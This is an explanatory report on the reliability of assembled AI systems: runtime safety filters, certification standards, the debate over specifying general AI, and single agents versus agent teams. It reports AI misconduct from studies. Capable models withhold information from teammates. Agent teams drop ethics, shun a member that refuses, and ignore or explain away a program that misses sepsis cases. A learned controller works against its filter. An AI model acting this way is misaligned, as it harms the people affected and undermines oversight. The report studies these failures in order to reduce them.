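Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16 fighter over five flights in September 2024. Their filter, Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path and checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. When the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the filter mixes in more of the backup's commands.

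The pilot tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, although the force on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's simple model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit as control shifted between pilot and filter.

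This was a test with a human pilot, not a learned controller. It is still relevant, because the filter uses only the commands and the state of the aircraft, whatever produces the commands. (Singletary heads a company that develops such safety technology.)

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) used a learned controller, but only in simulation. About 65 delivery drones flew crossing routes, and the controller told each one to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. It was trained with accurate satellite positions to keep drones at least 100 metres apart. The researchers then distorted the positions and speeds to hide the danger as much as possible.

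The study compared two filters that both calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the uncertain data. One filter overrode any action that failed a safety condition in that situation. The other gave that situation to the controller as input and let it choose the action. The table shows the number of times per simulation that two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

| Distortion of the data | No filter | Corrected input |
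|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Half of maximum | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Correcting the input reduced these near-collisions by about 90% on average. Overriding the controller's actions made no measurable difference. Zongo and Wei explain that the safety condition covered only the next second, while the controller had learned manoeuvres lasting many seconds, which the overrides disrupted. Correcting the input seemed to do harm when the data were accurate, but near-collisions rose only from two to eight in 100 simulations per setting, which could be chance.

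The result creates a problem for certification. Only the filter that overrides actions comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the controller, but that guarantee covers just the written condition. The filter did not improve safety, and near-collisions continued even though an action that met the condition was almost always available.

A learned controller can also work against its filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone with a learned component that corrects differences between the aircraft's expected and actual responses. When the filter weakens a command, the aircraft responds less than expected, so the learned component increases its correction. Its settings can rise to their limits and make the aircraft less stable. The remedy is to adjust the expected response whenever the filter intervenes, so that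 the component has no difference to correct.

All these filters act on dangers they can measure. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) proposes warning of poor performance earlier with a statistical model that uses a neural-network controller's internal activity to predict how well the controller will perform. The model can flag conditions outside those that engineers have validated, although its predictions may be less certain there. Engineers fit it to simulated data, so its predictions also depend on how realistic the simulation was.

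For the retailer's assistant, a filter could block any repair charge while the order record shows a valid warranty and, as the backup action, transfer the customer to a person. That takes a few lines of code. Misleading replies are much harder to filter because no instrument measures how misleading a reply is.

### What the standards cover

Standards for learned components are still developing. For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. It covers hardware faults and wrong or inadequate outputs from AI in production vehicles, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that its system is safe. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO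 has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026.

Singletary and colleagues cite ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time filters on aircraft, which ASTM revised in 2021. It sets out how a monitor and a trusted backup can limit the behaviour of a function too complex to verify in the usual way. This suits learned components because the main evidence concerns the monitor and the backup.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes a broader approach. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, so it also asks for evidence about the data, the training process, the conditions of use and monitoring in service. It adds that a tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. In an assembled system, whether a tool needs approval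 could therefore depend on whether a checker that uses the same model counts as independent.

EASA's rules were still proposals in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

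### Can anyone specify a general AI?

People also disagree about whether engineering practices like these can apply to general AI at all. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. Achiam also said that many people worried about AI rejected these practices, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam proposed writing hundreds of pages of specifications, with required behaviours and acceptable errors for each application.

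Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Byrnes previously worked at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and part of a solar probe. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. For example, a part might have to produce a measurement every few milliseconds with limited noise. They used models to predict the performance of the whole system from the properties of its parts. They then compared test measurements with those predictions, so a mismatch could reveal something the models had left out.

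Byrnes argues that a general AI able to found and run a company would have no such specification. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for its later cloud-computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do.

But Byrnes doesn't reject the practices. The solar probe had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, and Byrnes thinks a powerful AI will similarly have to behave well the first time it could take irreversible control. Byrnes considers deep understanding and careful testing the bare minimum for that, but says nobody yet knows how to achieve them. Achiam and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about whether writing long specifications now would help.

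Achiam's approach fits an assembled system better than it fits Byrnes's imagined company founder, because the retailer can specify what its order lookup and router must do, and roughly what its retriever must do. Byrnes's objection applies mainly to the language model at the core. Readers of Byrnes's post suggested several ways around it.

One suggestion is to specify only the outcomes that must not happen, as in Leveson's STPA. Byrnes answers that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it follows to the letter. If it follows their spirit, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to make an AI do that reliably.

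The F-16 trial supports the suggestion for outcomes that a program can measure and prevent. The filter kept the aircraft above a minimum altitude without a list of permitted manoeuvres. Byrnes's answer applies when the prohibition depends on judgement or the AI has a route that the filter doesn't cover. The drone's learned component pushed against its filter unintentionally, because it was built to close a gap. An agent that can write code has many more ways to reach a blocked goal than the drone did.

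Another reader proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and is isolated from other networks. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable, but someone has to know when to use it. In Paul and Nandy's incidents, people took days to notice silent failures.

Others suggested making narrow functions very reliable, for example by getting a single language model call to resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track, which may be 99.99% reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. The incident with the rescaled index is a small example. The language model hadn't changed, but the passages it received had, and its previously good answers became wrong.

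Attackers look for such changes deliberately. Even if each attempt independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, and a skilled attacker would do better than random attempts. Narrow functions are safer when a program can check every output, as a proof checker does in mathematics, because the check protects the system even when the inputs are unfamiliar. Without such a check, operators should treat a reliability figure as valid only for the conditions in which they measured it.

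The last proposal is to use redundancy across a data centre full of AI copies, much as institutions cope with unreliable people. It is meant to work whether 0.1% of the copies are misaligned or all of them are misaligned 0.1% of the time, but these two cases can be very different. Suppose three copies vote on an action. If one copy in 1,000 is bad and the bad copies occur independently, at least two of the three will be bad about three times in a million. If all copies share the same weights and misbehave in the same 0.1% of situations, the vote fails one time in 1,000, as often as a single copy would.

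Copies of a model are closer to the second case, though randomness and different contexts make them vary somewhat. They may also collude, which is one of the conditions on Dung and Mai's list. Before relying on a vote, an operator should put many copies in the same difficult situations and count how often they misbehave together.

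## Is a single model more reliable than an assembly?

Most defences against faults add components, such as a filter, a monitor or a second model that votes. A builder can also remove components and give one model the whole job. The retailer could drop its router, reranker and memory notes, and put the warranty documents and the customer's full history in the model's context window. The model would still need tools to look up orders and take payments. So in practice, the builder chooses how many parts make decisions and how much of the evidence each one receives.

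### The case for components

A specialised component can rule out a class of errors. The chess program Stockfish never plays an illegal move because its code generates only legal ones, while language models playing from memory have often broken the rules. A narrow component can also do less damage. If the retailer's router can output only one of eight labels, the worst it can do is send a question to the wrong branch. Engineers can test the router on a few thousand labelled questions and replace it without retraining the rest of the system, provided nothing else depends on its quirks.

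*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this argument to very capable AI. It proposes that many services with bounded tasks could together do everything expected of a general AI, including developing new services. No single agent would need broad goals. Developers could restrict the information and resources each service receives, and services could compete with and check one another. Drexler says this would make advanced AI easier to control but would not solve the control problem, and warns that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent. The patchwork AGI hypothesis predicts a similar structure. Mutual checking is the weakest part of the case today, because services that run on one language model share its mistakes.

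In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies such as nuclear plants, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Dividing an AI into modules helps with the speed at which trouble spreads, because a person or program can inspect what passes between them. It makes interactions easier to foresee only if the modules have few connections. Six components form 15 pairs, and a shared core can connect every pair in ways that don't appear on the engineers' diagram.

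### The case for one model

A single model can see the original evidence when it decides. In the launderette case, the booking agent saw only a one-line note. A model that had read the page and the order record together would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

A single model also has fewer interfaces, and every test of it tests the whole system. But testing has to cover more, because a change to the weights can affect any task. A single model has no internal boundaries, so if it reads a malicious web page and has permission to issue refunds, only something outside the model can separate the page's content from that permission.

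### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed three agents and checked their work. In a decentralised team, three agents debated. A hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

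The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so each member of a team had less computation for reasoning than an agent working alone. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

| Task set | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
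| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The changes are relative. The centralised teams raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, and the independent teams lowered success on planning from 57% to 17%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

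The financial questions divide easily among agents. One can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, while the orchestrator combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks are short, and each step depends on the last. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages about this work.

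### What "17 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's record. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% for single agents. Independent agents exchange no messages, so errors can't have spread between them. Nothing compared their outputs, and each agent's mistakes went straight into the joint answer.

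The researchers then fitted a regression to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on held-out data (*R*² = 0.373). A version with only ability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little predictive power.

The regression was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on newer models. For three that the researchers later tested on web research, it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first each time.

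The most robust result is that adding agents rarely helps where a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In a further check, this rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. It has exceptions, such as the small gain on office tasks, and the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 35% of the time could nearly triple its score, while one at 80% can improve by at most a quarter. Still, as models get better, more tasks will pass the threshold, and a single agent is the safer default for those tasks.

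The single agents in this study had tools, and the teams were mostly copies of one model, so the results are evidence about whether to split the reasoning among agents. They don't show that the retailer would do better without its search index or refund limits.

### The cost of splitting the evidence

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that coordination causes losses even when agents have plenty of room to talk, whereas a team on a fixed budget might fail simply because each member has too little computing power. They built 32 tasks that a single agent can usually solve when it has all the information. They then gave two copies of the same model half the information each, which was not enough to find the answer alone, and let them exchange up to 50 messages.

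The collaboration tax is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. The researchers measured it on 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs per task. The weakest models were roughly half as successful in pairs as alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs. Scores fell most on tasks about space and routes, because the agents had to agree on how to describe positions, and one misplaced step makes the rest of a path wrong.

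Failed conversations tended to go wrong in four ways: an agent stated a fact neither had been given, an agent didn't ask its partner for a missing fact, the pair didn't write down their combined information before deciding, or the second agent accepted the answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at all four problems recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests the models could do the reasoning but handled the conversation badly.

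Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Better models may not solve the problem. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result and the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Sun and colleagues measured whether agents can combine what they know, whereas these results also depended on whether agents chose to share it.

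In both experiments, the agents had to depend on each other. The retailer usually has a choice, and can avoid much of this loss of reliability by giving the booking agent the page and the order record as well as the note.

### One strong agent or several weaker ones?

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) work out when a team should beat a single agent with the same total budget. Their main model covers yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote, possibly in several layers. An agent's bias is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. For agents only slightly better than chance, they assume that an agent's bias grows with its computing budget *x* as *x*^*β*. Combining the votes of *N* agents multiplies the bias by about *N*^*s*.

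If a total budget *B* is divided equally, each agent has *B*/*N*, and the team's bias is proportional to

(*B*/*N*)^*β* × *N*^*s* = *B*^*β* × *N*^(*s* − *β*).

Adding agents therefore helps only if *s* is greater than *β*, meaning that combining votes gains more than the agents lose by having less computing power each. Messages that lose information and agents that fail together both reduce *s*. The context window also limits how many messages one agent can read, and extra layers of agents add handoffs.

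Suppose *β* is 0.3 and a single agent with the whole budget is right 60% of the time. With a third of the budget, it would be right 57.2% of the time. Three such agents with independent errors and perfect communication would reach 60.7% by majority vote, slightly better than the single agent. But if a common cause gives all three the same verdict a fifth of the time, and 5% of votes are misread, the team is right only about 59% of the time, slightly worse than the single agent.

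The researchers tested the theory in simulations that follow its own assumptions, and the values of *β* and *s* for a real system have to come from experiments. The theory also assumes that every agent answers the same question, so it is less informative about teams that divide the work, where Kim and colleagues found the largest gains.

Using different models doesn't remove the limit on voting. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a system which always returns one member's answer can't be right when every member is wrong. If all the models fail together on 4% of questions, no router or vote can exceed 96% accuracy. The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often they all fail together, so an operator has to count the joint failures directly. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between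 any two models' errors, and all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

### How large should a team be?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built eight web applications using between 1 and 32 agents. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because the experiment didn't compare the quality of the applications at different sizes. Total tokens rose with every increase in size, so eight agents used more than one, and their lower use per agent is no advantage if they produce the same program.

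The researchers also designed a team with specialised roles and a coordinator, and compared it with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 86% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82%. They used similar numbers of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. Most of the difference in quality came from two of the five applications, so this is weak evidence that the team was better.

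Communication grows quickly with team size when agents talk freely. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of reasoning turns rises roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with about 7 for one agent. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem show that this growth doesn't set a fixed limit on team size, although a proof checker could test their work and they didn't have to match one agent's budget.

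### Who is responsible for the whole?

Teams can also do worse on safety even when every member behaves well alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 business tasks that each contained an ethical problem. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher with refusals excluded. If one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

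In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis patients out of 100, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

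In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's ability or from a test of one agent.

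Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders who had one module each were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they often didn't discover that it missed cases. Those who did were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour in an agent, but here nobody was assigned to make the whole program safe.

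| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review of each module, even with safety instructions | Didn't close the gap |
| Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Didn't close the gap |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
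| One coder named as safety lead | Effective with three of five models |
| Safety lead and written specification | Matched single agents with all five models |

The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. This gave one agent the overview and authority that a single agent starts with. It also weakens the separation between components, because the lead can damage any module. The lead ran on the same model as the coders, so it may miss the same problems. Naming a lead addresses problems that agents notice but don't fix, or would notice if they looked.

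The single agent is also an imperfect standard, because the hospital should decide how to compromise when two goals conflict. The experiment shows only that dividing the work changed the compromise without anyone deciding to change it.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

Developers of driverless cars face a similar choice. A modular system has separate programs to detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into a path or into commands for steering and braking. Some designs fall in between, with recognisable modules that engineers train together.

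Training a system's components together can prevent some of the damage that patches cause. If engineers had trained the distance model and the car detectors in the *Fixes That Fail* experiment together to find cars, the training would have penalised the distance errors that made the detectors worse.

A modular design makes faults easier to locate. After the Cruise accident, investigators could trace the car's second movement to specific errors, including failing to detect where the woman was and misclassifying the collision as a side impact. An end-to-end network has no stage that outputs the type of collision unless engineers add one. The accident also shows how a wrong output from one stage can lead to the wrong action even when every later stage works as designed.

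Crash records don't yet show which design is safer. Companies that favour different designs also use different sensors and maps, drive on different roads, and differ in whether a person supervises the car. Even in a fair trial, if one design had an injury crash every million miles and the other every two million, each would need to drive about 47 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests on recorded drives are cheaper, but other drivers in a recording can't react to what the new system does.

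### When each design is more reliable

A single agent is usually better when each step depends on the last, when the relevant evidence fits in one context window, and when the agent already succeeds on about half the tasks or more. Splitting such work adds handoffs and gains little. A team is more promising when the work divides into parts that need little discussion, when a program or a well-informed coordinator can check the results, and when a single agent often fails. A team also needs someone or something responsible for the combined result.

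Separate components are useful even when one agent does all the reasoning. Ordinary code is more reliable than a language model at subtracting dates, and a limit on refunds is useful only if the model can't change it. The retailer could let one model read the customer's message, the full warranty page and the order record, and decide what to reply, while code calculates the expiry date and a separate service approves payments.

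That design still has a single point of failure. If the model is unavailable 1% of the time, so is the assistant, and a factual error in its weights affects every kind of question. The retailer's present assembly has the same weakness because it also depends on one model. Buying the router, reranker and reply writer from different companies could increase downtime. If each is independently unavailable 1% of the time and every answer needs all three, the assistant is unavailable about 3% of the time.

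Extra components protect against the loss of the model only if they can do some of its work. During an outage, a simple program could still read the order database and tell customers when their deliveries will arrive, and a person could answer warranty questions.
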